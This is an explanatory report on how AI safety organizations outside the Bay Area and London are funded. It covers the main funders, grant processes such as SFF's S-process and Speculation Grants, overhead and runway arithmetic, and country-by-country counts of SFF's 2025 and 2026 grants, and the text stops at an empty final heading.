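# How AI safety organizations outside the Bay Area and London are funded

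## What these organizations are and how nonprofits are paid for

AI safety is the field of research and policy aimed at preventing advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Its central concern is catastrophic AI risk, meaning harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control over AI systems. People work on AI safety in AI companies, universities, government institutes and independent nonprofits. Most of the nonprofits outside the San Francisco Bay Area and London depend on money raised elsewhere, much of it from a few donors in or connected to the American technology industry.

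The field is small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a count posted on the forum LessWrong, estimates that it has about 1,100 full-time staff worldwide, with roughly 600 doing technical work at some 70 organizations and 500 doing non-technical work at 49. These figures are guesses based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. One commenter noticed that the author kept revising the figures for past years upward, and thought the true total could be 50% higher, or even double. The count does not break down staff by country.

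Technical research means experiments on AI models. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* gives as examples METR in Berkeley, which tests whether models can copy themselves without help, and Apollo Research in London, which looks for deception and scheming. Policy work means writing for and talking to policymakers. Digital Watch's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance* describes the institute as a Geneva think tank that studies international AI governance, brings engineers and officials together, and teaches diplomats about frontier AI. Training means courses and fellowships that bring new people into the field. Many groups do more than one of these. The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA) in Paris does research, teaching and policy analysis, according to its newsletter issue *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA*.

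Little of this work has a buyer. An official may find a briefing on the EU's AI Act useful and still not pay for it, and once it is online anyone can read it for free. The companies that build AI models are natural customers for safety tests, but a tester who depends on their fees has a reason to go easy on them. Some groups and funders therefore restrict such money by policy. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank that works on AI and other technologies, states in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) that it accepts no primary funding from governments or corporations.

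The Paris Peace Forum and CeSIA consulted researchers and funders in ten countries, and the Forum's resulting white paper (2026) concludes that funding for public-interest research on AI misuse falls short of the need. CeSIA has an obvious stake in that conclusion, but the economics are ordinary. When everyone benefits from work that nobody can be charged for, donors or taxpayers pay for it.

### Hubs and non-hub groups

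In this report, "hub" means the Bay Area or London, where most AI safety funders, laboratories and organizations are based. London became a hub fairly recently. Mediafax's *Silicon Valley are un nou rival*, a Romanian summary of an article in *Nature*, attributes its rise to DeepMind, the universities, the growing London offices of OpenAI and Anthropic, and the government's AI Security Institute, which tests models that companies voluntarily submit before release.

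A non-hub group is an AI safety organization or project whose staff work mainly outside the hubs. This includes groups in Boston and Oxford, but groups outside the United States and Britain face harder financial problems. A group in Prague or Nairobi, unlike one in Boston, uses a different currency from Berkeley and falls under different charity law. Groups outside the two countries are also ineligible for some funding. For example, in September 2026 Mercor, an AI-data company, announced a $5 million safety research fund limited to applicants based in the United States or Britain.

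The definition depends on where people work, and some groups fit it badly. A fully remote team may have no majority in any one place. The Institute for Law & AI is American but has an EU team with its own outside funder. That team counts as a non-hub group, yet a grants database may well list its money under the parent's American address. The Alignment of Complex Systems group at Charles University in Prague is clearly outside the hubs, but a university can supply its labs with rooms, payroll and accountants, so their finances look little like those of an independent charity. Groups also move. BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety careers, moved its headquarters to San Francisco in 2026.

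### Five sources of income

The largest sums come from grants by foundations and very rich individuals. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), makes grants of $12,000 to $160 million, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of funders current to 1 November 2026. Groups cannot always apply for these grants. Coefficient's staff find most grantees through their own research, although it also runs open calls and promises decisions on them within three months. Macroscopic, a Swiss funder that makes grants of $100,000 to $15 million, does not answer most proposals.

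Applicants can wait months for a decision, even when anyone may apply. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organizes grant rounds for the Estonian investor Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, also for Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Its main 2026 round closed on 22 April, and SFF published the results on 30 September. The average recommendation was about $550,000, enough to run a small group for a year. Grants of this type usually last between one and three years. BlueDot's 2025 grant from Coefficient was much larger and at the top of that range, at $25.6 million over three years. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, lists a smaller grant of $301,600 to Future Matters, a nonprofit in Berlin.

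Regranting is faster, and the grants are smaller. A donor gives money to an intermediary or a chosen individual, who decides which projects to fund. On Manifund's platform, where proposals and grants are public, awards go up to $500,000 and can arrive within days. BlueDot gives "rapid grants" of up to $20,000 after an average of five days, and the application takes about fifteen minutes. A regrantor's budget can limit the size of a grant. Manifund records one to SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management and rates AI companies' safety practices. Adam Gleave, the regrantor, wrote that he would in principle gladly fund the next $300,000 of its needs, but he had about $125,000 left for the year's grants and gave SaferAI most of it. Regrants are good for starting something or filling a gap, but a group of any size needs several at once.

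Local donors are foundations and individuals in the group's own country or region. Their advantages are that they may know the place and their money may not have to cross a border. The clearest AI safety example is in Berlin, where in September 2026 the investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years through the GTR AI Safety Fund. Applicants send one to three pages and a CV, and the fund aims to give a first response within 21 days. Local donors may also fund groups elsewhere. The GTR fund has no geographic focus, and its past grantees include Apollo Research in London as well as German groups.

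There are more European donors with a wider interest in AI and society, but competition for their money is heavy. The European AI & Society Fund's *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026* (2026) reports €2.4 million of new grants in 2025 and a record 325 proposals for a single call. The fund also renewed only 14 of the 24 existing grantees it reassessed, according to its *€1.8 million to sustain 14 public interest organisations*.

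Public research grants come from science ministries, research councils and similar agencies. They can be large, and they don't depend on one donor's opinions, but the agency sets the topic and often decides what kind of institution may apply. AI Forge, an American government program on AI interpretability and control, offers about $1.5 million over one year to university-led teams, and its current call is open only to universities in the United States. Public agencies do sometimes fund organizations abroad. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency funds a project that the Brussels-based Centre for Future Generations runs with British researchers and the OECD. That project is about governing climate-cooling technologies rather than AI, so it shows only that cross-border funding is possible.

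Contracts differ from all four kinds of grant because the payer is buying something. A ministry or an EU body specifies a report, a test or a training course, and the supplier has to deliver it on the agreed terms. Governments award most sizeable contracts by tender, a public competition that they sometimes split into separately awarded parts called lots. The sums can be far larger than a regrantor could offer. A forum post titled *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* advertised one such opening. A contract lasts only as long as the job. The supplier has little say over the subject and may have to spend the money before being paid.

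### Core funding, project grants and indirect costs

Core funding, also called general or unrestricted support, is money that an organization can spend on anything within its mission, including rent and administration. A project grant can be spent only on a specified piece of work. CeSIA's *From Nobel Signatures to Binding Red Lines* is a typical project request, for $150,000 to $400,000 to fund a campaign to turn an international appeal for limits on AI into agreements between governments. Under the platform's rules, if pledges total less than $150,000, donors get them back and CeSIA receives nothing.

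Core funding and long-term funding are different, though easily confused. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists two grants for a series of international scientific meetings on AI safety. The 2026 grant is labeled "core support", but it lasts only twelve months and, at $150,000, is half the size of the previous one. By contrast, Open Future, a European digital-policy nonprofit outside the AI safety field, received a one-year grant of €210,000 from the Open Society Foundations in 2021 and then, in 2023, $300,000 of general support spread over three years. The second grant was worth less than half as much per year, but it let the group sign a lease or an employment contract with some confidence.

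Indirect costs, or overheads, are expenses such as rent, accounting and management that belong to no single project. Organizations classify these expenses differently, so comparing their overhead percentages is close to useless unless the definitions match. The Centre for Future Generations reports that direct project costs make up just under half of its spending and core costs a similar share, but its core costs include communications and public affairs, which another group might charge to projects. I4CE, a climate think tank of comparable size, reports operating costs of 11% of spending in *Financial transparency*, because it counts its managers and administrators under staff.

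Small groups sometimes look cheaper to run than they are because they don't pay some overheads, such as a director's salary. When Gleave made his grant to SaferAI, its executive director drew no salary and supported himself from other grants. One planned use of new funding was to put him on the payroll.

Runway is the number of months an organization can keep operating on the cash it holds, calculated by dividing that cash by monthly spending. Only cash the organization is free to use should count, since a grant for a conference can't be used to pay rent. In 2025 the Centre for Future Generations spent €7.28 million against income of €5.58 million and covered the difference from reserves, as planned. This reduced its reserves by about €142,000 a month, which it can sustain only until they run out.

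### A worked example

The budget below is invented. It describes a policy group with six staff in a European capital, with salaries and prices chosen to be plausible and easy to add up.

| Item | Cost per year |
| --- | --- |
| Director, gross salary | €80,000 |
| Three policy researchers at €55,000 | €165,000 |
| Communications and events officer | €48,000 |
| Operations manager | €47,000 |
| Employer's social contributions, at 25% of salaries | €85,000 |
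| Six desks in a shared office | €28,800 |
| Bookkeeping, payroll, audit and legal advice | €24,000 |
| Travel and events | €36,000 |
| Design, translation and publishing | €14,000 |
| Software, laptops and insurance | €12,200 |
| Contingency | €10,000 |
| **Total** | **€550,000** |

Salaries and social contributions come to €425,000, or 77% of the total. The share varies considerably among real groups. I4CE spends 81% on its team, while the Centre for Future Generations, which spends heavily on programme delivery and support functions, spends 53%. Either way, a group that loses income can save only so much on travel and printing before it has to lay people off.

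If the operations manager, half of the director's time, the office, bookkeeping, software and contingency count as indirect costs, they add up to €183,750, a third of the budget. That is about 50 cents of support for each euro of direct work.

A foundation offers this group €150,000 for a year's study of how companies should report AI accidents. The grant covers two researchers (€137,500 with social contributions) and €12,500 of travel, but no overhead. The project's fair share of the group's overhead is about €75,000, which the group has to find elsewhere. Some funders pay part of this. The Foresight Institute, which funds AI projects and prefers people who work at its San Francisco or Berlin sites, limited overhead to 10% in its 2026 call. With the same limit, this grant would include up to about €15,000 for overhead, leaving a gap of about €60,000.

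Whether the group should refuse depends on who does the work. If core money already pays the two researchers, the grant frees €137,500 of that money, and the group is better off even if the grant doesn't cover overheads. If the group has to hire two new people, it takes on the extra cost of desks, payroll and supervision with no income to cover it.

The problem becomes serious when every grant is of this kind. Suppose the group starts the year with €275,000 of free reserves, which is six months' runway at €45,833 a month. It wins €366,250 in project grants, enough to cover all of its direct work, and delivers everything it promised. It still has to pay €183,750 of uncovered overheads from its reserves, which leaves it with about two months' runway by December.

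### Influence and durability

A group in that position has strong reasons to propose work that funders are likely to pay for, and when most of the likely funders are abroad, its choice of topics may drift toward theirs. Foreign funders may also pick groups that already share their concerns, in which case the money affects which groups survive but not what they believe. Lists of grants would look similar under either explanation. Frank accounts would help to tell them apart, but these are scarce. The European AI & Society Fund's *Who's funding AI & Society work in Europe?* (2023) found that the fund's grantees were anxious about discussing their finances openly because they feared losing grants, and SaferAI does not publish a full list of its funders.

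So there are two questions to examine using the evidence, one about influence and one about durability. Do non-hub groups work on different things because of where their money comes from? If the main foreign donors stopped giving, how many months could these groups carry on, and who would replace the money?

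## How much AI safety money reaches groups outside the United States and Britain

American and British funders expect to give about three times as much to AI safety in 2026 as they gave in 2025. None of them appears to say how much goes to each country. The best public evidence is SFF's list of grants for 2026, which names each grant's legal recipient. Between 10% and 16% of the money on that list goes to groups outside the United States and Britain, depending on how one counts. SFF provides only about 4% of the year's total, and the split for the rest is unknown.

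### What the main funders give

The totals below come from Manifund and were current on 1 November 2026.

| Funder | 2025 | Basis | 2026, expected | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | Count of public grants | $1B | Its stated plan for all catastrophic risks |
| OpenAI Foundation (nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI) | $0 | No grants yet | $250M | Estimate; no grant list published |
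| Longview Philanthropy (adviser to large donors) | $60M | Statement by a staff member | $200M | Target in hiring materials, since removed |
| SFF | $35M | Count of published recommendations | $64M | Count, main round only |
| Lightcone Commons (joint grant rounds for several donors) | $0 | Launched in 2026 | $45M | Its own forecast for the first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (pooled fund for urgent gaps) | $15M | Estimate | $40M | Private communications |
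| Schmidt Sciences (mainly university research) | $10M | Announced program | $20M | Estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | $0.01M | Count of public grants | $11M | Projection; $9.15M counted so far |
| Manifund | $6M | Platform records | $8M | Projection; $7.05M counted so far |
| Transformative AI Fund (formerly the Long-Term Future Fund) | $1.2M | Count of public grants | $4M | Estimate |

The rows add up to about $536 million for 2025 and $1.64 billion for 2026. Both sums include some money twice. For instance, Coefficient supports BlueDot, and the Long-Term Future Fund put about $2 million into the first Lightcone round.

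The 2025 sum is more reliable than the 2026 sum because more than four fifths of it comes from counts of public grants. The 2026 sum is mostly planned spending. In mid-October, Coefficient's public lists showed $287 million of grants for the year, compared with a planned $1 billion that also covers risks other than AI, such as pandemics. Some of the smaller figures are also uncertain. In its bulletin, Manifund expects $40 million from the Tactical Opportunities Fund, but the estimate in its grants database, Trace, is $25 million.

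The table leaves out funders rooted in continental Europe, such as Macroscopic and the GTR fund, as well as Astralis, which is British and Swedish. It also leaves out pooled public money such as the British government's Alignment Project.

### Two counts of the same list

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended 115 grants worth $63.13 million in its 2026 Main Round. SFF names each project and the charity, university or company that receives the money, so the grants can be counted by the country where the recipient is legally based. Counting by where staff work is less precise because SFF does not list staff locations. The right-hand columns below list each group under the country where it is known to be based or, if that is unknown, under its recipient's country.

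| Country | Grants, by legal seat | Amount | Grants, by place of work | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Netherlands | 5 | $2.77M | 4 | $2.73M |
| Singapore | 2 | $1.64M | 2 | $1.64M |
| Czech Republic | 3 | $0.69M | 3 | $1.62M |
| Kenya | 0 | $0 | 1 | $0.58M |
| Australia | 1 | $0.53M | 1 | $0.53M |
| Switzerland | 1 | $0.28M | 1 | $0.28M |
| Germany | 1 | $0.17M | 2 | $0.21M |
| France | 1 | $0.20M | 1 | $0.20M |
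| Estonia | 1 | $0.03M | 1 | $0.03M |
| **Outside the US and Britain** | **15** | **$6.30M (10%)** | **16** | **$7.82M (12%)** |
| US or Britain | 97 | $55.20M | 96 | $53.69M |
| Unclear | 3 | $1.63M | 3 | $1.63M |

Three grants account for nearly all of the difference. The Alignment of Complex Systems group (ACS) works in Prague, but its $1.58 million goes to an American charity, Epistea US. The ILINA Program, which trains AI safety researchers in Nairobi, receives its $580,000 through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) in California. Conversely, Simplex is a research group that works mainly in the Bay Area, but its $647,000 goes to Epistea's Czech association.

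Timaeus, The Future Society, AI Safety Camp and ALLFED have people in several countries, so they have no clear home country. Counting all their grants as going outside the United States and Britain would raise the share to 16%, but that is too high because some of their staff are American or British. The three unclear grants could add at most another 2.6 percentage points. SFF also supports work on biosecurity and longevity, but excluding the most obvious of those grants changes the share by less than one percentage point.

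The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) allows the same calculation for the previous year. About ten grants worth $2.2 million, or 6% of the $34.33 million total, went to groups legally based outside the United States and Britain. Counted by place of work, the share was about 8%. Between 2025 and 2026, the round nearly doubled in size, and the amount for groups outside the two countries grew by more than two and a half times.

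### What distorts such counts

Fiscal sponsors cause the most trouble for a count by legal seat, because a group's country can change on paper without anyone moving. In 2025 the money for ACS went to Epistea's Czech association. If it had gone there again in 2026, the share by legal seat would have been 12.5% instead of 10%. In 2024 the Czech association received $505,000 for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group in Berkeley, and $64,000 for ACS. A count by address would have assigned all of that money to Prague, although most of it was for the Berkeley group.

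British groups are affected as well. The Oxford China Policy Lab's $1.6 million goes to BERI, so legal seat is a poor way to separate American from British money. This is one reason to treat the two countries together.

Some of the money may also never arrive. SFF makes part of its recommendations as matching pledges, which it pays only if the group raises money from other donors. It introduced these in 2025, partly to help groups become less dependent on it, and gave applicants who accepted them a boost in the evaluation. Sums with SFF's mark for such pledges make up a fifth of the 2026 money for groups working outside the United States and Britain, compared with about a seventh of the whole round. The proportion is 51% for the Singapore AI Safety Hub and 79% for ILINA. An organization in Nairobi probably knows fewer potential donors than one in Berkeley, so the published amounts may overstate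 what more remote groups will receive.

Multi-year grants distort comparisons between years. Coefficient's three-year grant to BlueDot makes up 6% of Coefficient's 2025 total if the full amount is counted in that year. The dates Coefficient assigns to grants can also change. In the two weeks before 1 October 2026, the 2025 total for one of its two relevant funds fell from $97 million to $85 million, apparently because Coefficient had re-dated or reclassified grants.

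Other grants are missing from the lists. Coefficient says it committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025. Its database shows only $324.3 million for its entire main AI fund, which is meant to cover more than those three areas. At least $26.7 million is therefore missing or recorded elsewhere.

The largest grant known to be missing from the main AI fund's public list for 2026 is $160 million to Resolution, which Coefficient announced in July. The listed grants total $240.6 million. If, for example, a tenth of that money went outside the United States and Britain, adding the Resolution grant would lower the share to 6% if Resolution's staff work in either country, or raise it to 46% if they work elsewhere. A percentage means little when one grant can change it that much, so a median or a count of grants would be more informative.

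Databases of large grants don't show the small grants that intermediaries make. BlueDot had made 1,276 grants by 1 November, averaging about $7,200. Many of the recipients could live in India or Brazil, but these databases record their money only as a payment to BlueDot.

For these reasons it would be a mistake to apply SFF's percentages to the whole field. Doing so would put the 2026 total for groups outside the two countries between $160 million and $260 million, but Coefficient alone accounts for about three fifths of the expected giving and may spread its money quite differently. The firm figure is the $7.8 million from SFF, of which $1.6 million depends on matching.

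### Where the money goes

Continental Europe receives about $5.1 million of the $7.8 million. Three fifths of that goes to two organizations, ACS and PauseAI Global. PauseAI Global, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, gets $1.5 million through a Dutch foundation. Most other European grants are much smaller. CeSIA in Paris gets $198,000, of which $53,000 is a pledge, and a laboratory at the Technical University of Munich gets $170,000.

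Funding for European groups also varies widely from year to year. The Legal Safety Lab in the Netherlands went from $29,000 in 2024 to $101,000 in 2025 and $771,000 in 2026. SaferAI received $95,000 and then $311,000, and does not appear on the 2026 list. The Simon Institute in Geneva fell from $400,000 to $281,000, and nearly half of the new sum is a pledge. Langsikt, a Norwegian policy center, received $199,000 in 2024 and nothing in the two main rounds since. A group can be missing from a list without having been rejected. It may not have applied, and SFF's operating company admitted in September that it had not carried out some grants the 2026 evaluators recommended.

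In East and Southeast Asia, all the SFF money goes to Singapore. SFF's funding for the Singapore AI Safety Hub rose from $336,000 in 2025 to $970,000 in 2026, and the hub also receives $667,000 on behalf of a project called Neo Research. Astralis supports the hub as well. No recipient in China, Japan or South Korea appears in SFF's main rounds from 2024 to 2026. Funders do pay for work about China. The Oxford China Policy Lab's $1.6 million is almost as much as the hub's 2026 grant and the Neo Research grant combined.

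ILINA is the only clearly African group on the recent lists. Its total rose from $369,000 to $580,000, but the part that doesn't depend on matching fell to $121,000. The Foresight Institute has also added a small community site in Cape Town to its network.

Australia has one large recipient at a time. In 2024 a laboratory at the Australian National University received $480,000. In 2026 Good Ancestors Policy, which works on Australian government policy, received $532,000, up from $171,000 in 2024.

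Canada has well-known AI researchers but receives little of this money. In 2025, SFF recommended $101,000 for a language-processing group at the University of Toronto, and later split the sum equally between that group and the University of Michigan. Mila, the AI institute in Montreal, received $29,000 in 2024 for work on hardware safeguards, from two other donors who took part in an SFF round. SFF's 2026 list has no Canadian recipient. Coefficient has promised an unlisted grant of $10 million for an institute being set up by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who has long taught in Toronto. If the institute opens there, its grant will exceed the total that SFF's 2026 round recommended for groups outside the United States and Britain.

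No recipient legally based in India or Latin America appears in SFF's main rounds for 2024, 2025 or 2026. Money may still reach people there through American sponsors or small personal grants. India's law on foreign contributions gives donors another reason to avoid paying an organization there directly.

### Why so little leaves the two countries

A fair share would depend on how many people work on AI safety in each country, which nobody seems to have counted. If nine tenths of them live in the United States and Britain, SFF's split is about what one would expect. A fair share would also depend on salaries, because a tenth of the money can support more than a tenth of the staff where pay is lower.

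One common explanation is that few good applications come from outside the United States and Britain. Figures on applications by country would settle the question, but the funders do not appear to publish them. When SFF had more money to give, it found several recipients that were not on its 2025 list, including PauseAI Global, Neo Research and the Munich laboratory, which is some evidence against a severe shortage. The European AI & Society Fund received a very large number of proposals, so many European organizations are looking for money to work on AI, though most of them probably work on problems other than catastrophic risk. There is no comparable evidence for India and Latin America, and a lack of established groups may well be the main reason little money reaches them.

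Weak connections to funders are a more plausible explanation. Judging by Manifund's bulletin, funders that take general applications account for about $132 million of the $1.64 billion expected in 2026, or 8%. Coefficient's open calls add to this, but it finds most grantees itself. Longview, the Tactical Opportunities Fund and the OpenAI Foundation had no open application route on 1 November. A researcher who has never met these funders has few ways to reach them, and someone in Nairobi or São Paulo is less likely to meet them than someone in Berkeley.

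Even an open application can depend on knowing people. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) guarantees consideration in its rounds only to applicants who first win a Speculation Grant, a quick award that one of about 40 individuals approves from a personal budget. In 2025, SFF divided its evaluators into three panels. The six members of the main panel recommended $17,000 for ACS and nothing for SaferAI, while the three members of a panel focused on freedom recommended $689,000 for ACS and $307,000 for SaferAI. The main panel might have recommended more without the freedom panel, since evaluators adjusted their views as they talked. But the two grants made up nearly half of the money SFF sent outside the United States and Britain that year, and they depended largely on three people's opinions.

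New groups also struggle because the funds that specialize in small first grants have had little to give. The Long-Term Future Fund gave $5 million to $6 million a year until 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025, and it closed in August 2026. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, which announces its successor, argues that early-stage work needs many more funders and evaluators because new projects will keep starting small. The new fund began with about $1 million. BlueDot's rapid growth as a grantmaker fills some of the gap. The shortage hurts beginners everywhere, but probably most where no established organization can take them on.

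Donors may also believe that work has more effect near the AI companies and the governments that regulate them. Some, such as Mercor, restrict their money to those places. NVIDIA promised $250 million worth of computing over five years to safety and security research in Britain. BlueDot's move to San Francisco, where it plans a campus for more than 200 people, suggests a similar view about training. Astralis, by contrast, concentrates on Asia and Europe because it considers the work there neglected.

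SFF's two donors, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, chose from the same pool of applicants in its 2026 round. Tallinn gave 13.6% of his $34.1 million to groups legally based outside the United States and Britain, while Moskovitz gave 5.7% of his $29 million. Counted by where the groups work, the shares were 17% and 6%. A shortage of applicants can't explain a difference this large. Moskovitz may have had reasons other than geography, though, since he also finances Coefficient and may have left some groups to its staff.

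## Grants from the largest philanthropic funders

At Coefficient Giving, one staff member investigates a group and argues its case to senior colleagues. The Survival and Flourishing Fund asks about a dozen part-time evaluators to rate applicants numerically, and an algorithm combines the ratings. Longview Philanthropy mostly advises rich donors, who make the grants themselves. Groups outside the Bay Area and London can get money through all three, but they are harder for funders to notice and often wait longer to be paid.

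### How Coefficient investigates and pays

Most grants begin when a staff member, called the investigator, identifies a group that might receive a grant and arranges a conversation. Under the procedure in Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, the investigator then writes a short note for senior staff. If they like the idea, the group explains what it wants to do, what could go wrong and how it would use grants of different sizes. This investigation takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the group's time. Complex or multi-year grants usually take four to six months.

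The investigator next writes a fuller case, and senior staff often decide within one or two weeks. Sometimes they narrow the project or add money for a new hire. Over 99.5% of the grants they approve are funded. Coefficient generally recommends the grant to a partner, such as the Silicon Valley Community Foundation or the Good Ventures Foundation, which carries out legal checks and pays the money.

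Groups that answer an open call can skip the first step, because they have already sent a proposal. On 1 November 2026, Coefficient had one open call for training programs, events, coworking spaces and similar projects, and another for programs and events on catastrophic risks and related topics. A team running a fellowship in São Paulo can therefore apply directly. It is less clear how a policy institute or technical laboratory should apply, although one Coefficient team also takes general applications.

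Coefficient takes longer to pay grantees outside the United States. In 2024 the median wait was 22 days for American nonprofits and 40 days for foreign ones, and 50 days for American universities and 76 days for foreign ones. Coefficient is inconsistent about whether it counts from conditional approval or from the formal approval that follows, so the full wait after conditional approval may be somewhat longer.

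The difference comes largely from legal checks. For an American charity, staff normally look up its status in a tax database. For a foreign nonprofit, they typically follow one of two American compliance procedures, which Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* says commonly take 45 to 90 days. They also check key staff and board members against American sanctions lists. Coefficient asks for governing documents in English, helps with translation if necessary, and prefers to pay in local currency. Some foreign groups already have a certificate that Coefficient can buy from a specialist service, which shortens the process considerably. These certificates may be why the median is below the usual range. A group receiving its first American grant should probably plan for the longer wait.

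A group can't charge expenses from before the start date to the grant. If the grant is for a specific project, the group must return whatever it hasn't spent or committed by the end date, unless Coefficient agrees to an extension.

Coefficient typically limits indirect costs to 15% of direct costs, with a fixed limit of 10% for universities. In the earlier example, a €150,000 study needed about €75,000 of overhead. A 15% allowance would provide at most €22,500, so the group would still have to find more than €50,000. General support grants avoid most of this shortfall.

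### Renewal and exit

After a grant is paid, the investigator usually asks for an update about every six months, by phone or on a form. Foreign organizations without American tax-exempt status must also send written reports for legal reasons. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation collects some of these, and Coefficient's staff typically don't see them. Coefficient advises grantees to spend as little time as possible on the reports.

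Renewing a grant requires a new investigation, which focuses more on what the group has achieved. The most detailed public account of the process, Coefficient Giving's *The Farm Animal Welfare Grantee Experience*, covers farm animal welfare grants, so the AI teams may do some things differently. The animal welfare team prefers two-year grants and aims to start the renewal investigation at least three months before a grant ends. When it decides not to renew a renewable grant, it often gives an exit grant of one more year's funding at the same annual level, but it doesn't guarantee one. One-off project grants usually just end.

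Three months may not be enough time for a foreign group to receive a grant. The investigation takes one to three months, the decision one or two weeks, and payment a median of 40 days, for a total of two and a half to nearly five months. In the slower case, the group has to cover almost two months from reserves, which would cost the six-person group in the worked example about €80,000. Renewals can be quicker than first grants, but half of foreign nonprofits wait more than 40 days for payment.

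### Project Tailwind

Coefficient opened another route in September 2026 with Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders of new AI safety organizations. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* for the call set out three funding bands:

| Band | Amount | Usual duration | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-seed | $200,000 to $2 million | 9 to 18 months | Develop an idea and build a team |
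| Seed | $2 million to $20 million | 18 to 36 months | Launch and expand an organization |
| Scale | $20 million to $200 million or more | Not stated | Create a large organization or expand a proven one |

Founders first express interest. Coefficient then invites promising ones to send a proposal and attend a short pitch meeting, though especially strong candidates may skip the proposal. It aims to decide quickly after the meeting. Founders can ask for seed money after only three months of pre-seed work if the idea is going well. They don't need a legal entity for a pre-seed grant, but for a seed grant they need either their own entity or a fiscal sponsor.

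These are large sums for groups outside the hubs. The smallest Tailwind grant is slightly more than the $198,000 that SFF recommended for CeSIA in 2026. Running the worked example's six-person group for three years would cost €1.65 million, around the boundary between pre-seed and seed. Tailwind is therefore of little use to small groups that don't want to grow.

Founders can apply from abroad, but Coefficient warns that people and organizations outside the United States sometimes wait longer for money or face additional requirements. Its software also rejects submissions that appear to be AI-generated. Founders who write poor English and draft their applications with a language model therefore risk a rejection that native speakers can easily avoid.

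### The S-process

SFF uses the S-process, short for "simulation process". Each evaluator, called a recommender, states how valuable each additional dollar would be to an applicant. This value falls as the grant grows, since the first $100,000 might pay for a researcher the group badly needs and the fifth $100,000 for a nicer office. The donor makes similar judgments about how much money to entrust to each recommender. Software then simulates how the recommenders would spend the donor's money, a little at a time.

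Suppose a donor has $400,000 and trusts two recommenders, Anna and Ben, equally. Three applicants each ask for $200,000. To keep the arithmetic short, Anna and Ben take turns giving $100,000 at a time. The table shows how much each of them values a dollar in an applicant's first and second $100,000.

| Recommender and amount | Prague laboratory | Nairobi program | Berkeley laboratory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
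| Anna, first $100,000 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| Anna, second $100,000 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Ben, first $100,000 | 2 | 9 | 7 |
| Ben, second $100,000 | 1 | 8 | 5 |

1. Anna gives $100,000 to Prague, which she values at 10.
2. Ben gives $100,000 to Nairobi, which he values at 9.
3. Prague's next $100,000 is now worth 6 to Anna, so she gives to Berkeley, at 8.
4. Berkeley already has its first $100,000, and Ben values its second at 5. He values Nairobi's second at 8, so Nairobi gets the money.

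Nairobi receives $200,000, and Prague and Berkeley receive $100,000 each. If the software had averaged the two sets of values first, Berkeley would have received $200,000 and the other two would have received $100,000 each. If Anna had been the only recommender, Prague and Berkeley would have received $200,000 each and Nairobi would have received nothing.

This system favors a group that one evaluator likes very much, even if the others have never heard of it, over a group that everybody considers fairly good. SFF partly corrects for this with a "synthetic mean recommender", a simulated evaluator that uses the average of everyone's values. The donor can also make final adjustments.

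Groups outside the hubs varied in how many of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's panels supported them in 2025. According to the fund, the Simon Institute's entire $400,000 came from the six-person main panel. ILINA's $369,000 came from the main panel, the three-person fairness panel and the synthetic mean, so it depended less on any one panel's preferences.

Applicants can't predict how much each SFF panel will recommend. SFF expected the three-person freedom panel to recommend $2 million to $4 million in 2026, but Manifund reports that it recommended $31.2 million, about half of the round. SFF also has no renewal procedure like Coefficient's, so every group has to apply again, often to different recommenders. A round takes six to eight months.

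The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) allows grants to charities in any country except American adversaries. A nonprofit project without charity status needs a fiscal sponsor. Recommended grants are not always made. SFF warned in 2025 that it might not complete grants that were logistically difficult or time-consuming, a problem more likely to affect a small foreign charity than an American one. In October 2026 it withdrew a recommendation because of the recipient's public statements.

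### Speculation Grants

A Speculation Grant guarantees a group a place in a round and provides money before the round finishes. Over 95% of the applications that SFF evaluated in past rounds had received one. The people who approve these grants, called Speculators, typically have a budget of $400,000 each. They can approve a grant within a week of the application, and most recipients have the money within a month of approval.

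SFF subtracts a group's Speculation Grant from its later recommendation and pays the difference. If the recommendation is smaller than the Speculation Grant, the group keeps the whole grant. ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after global catastrophes, got a $40,000 Speculation Grant in 2025 and then a recommendation of $30,000, so it kept the $40,000. ILINA's Speculation Grant was $210,000, more than half of its eventual total. For a group with little money left, getting funds early may matter more than the size of the final award.

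Speculators also have a reason to guess what the recommenders will like. In an example from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF's Speculation Grants Program*, a Speculator with a $200,000 budget approves a $50,000 grant. The recommenders in the next round rate it highly, which adds $99,000 to her budget and leaves her with $249,000 for future grants. A poor rating would have shrunk her budget. A Speculator who knows a good group in Nairobi may therefore hesitate to fund it if she expects the recommenders to know nothing about it, even though SFF allows her to.

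### Longview's recommendations

Longview designs giving plans for people who give at least $1 million a year and runs funds that pool donors' money. One of these, the Frontier AI Fund, supported 18 organizations in its first nine months. Longview finds most grantees through its own research.

A group can't easily cultivate donors it has never met, so it has to impress Longview's staff. One good assessment may lead to money from several people, but if Longview changes its mind, those donors may all leave at about the same time. Coefficient is expanding its own advice to major philanthropists, so more of the field's money could come to depend on the judgments of the same few people.

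### Where distance hurts

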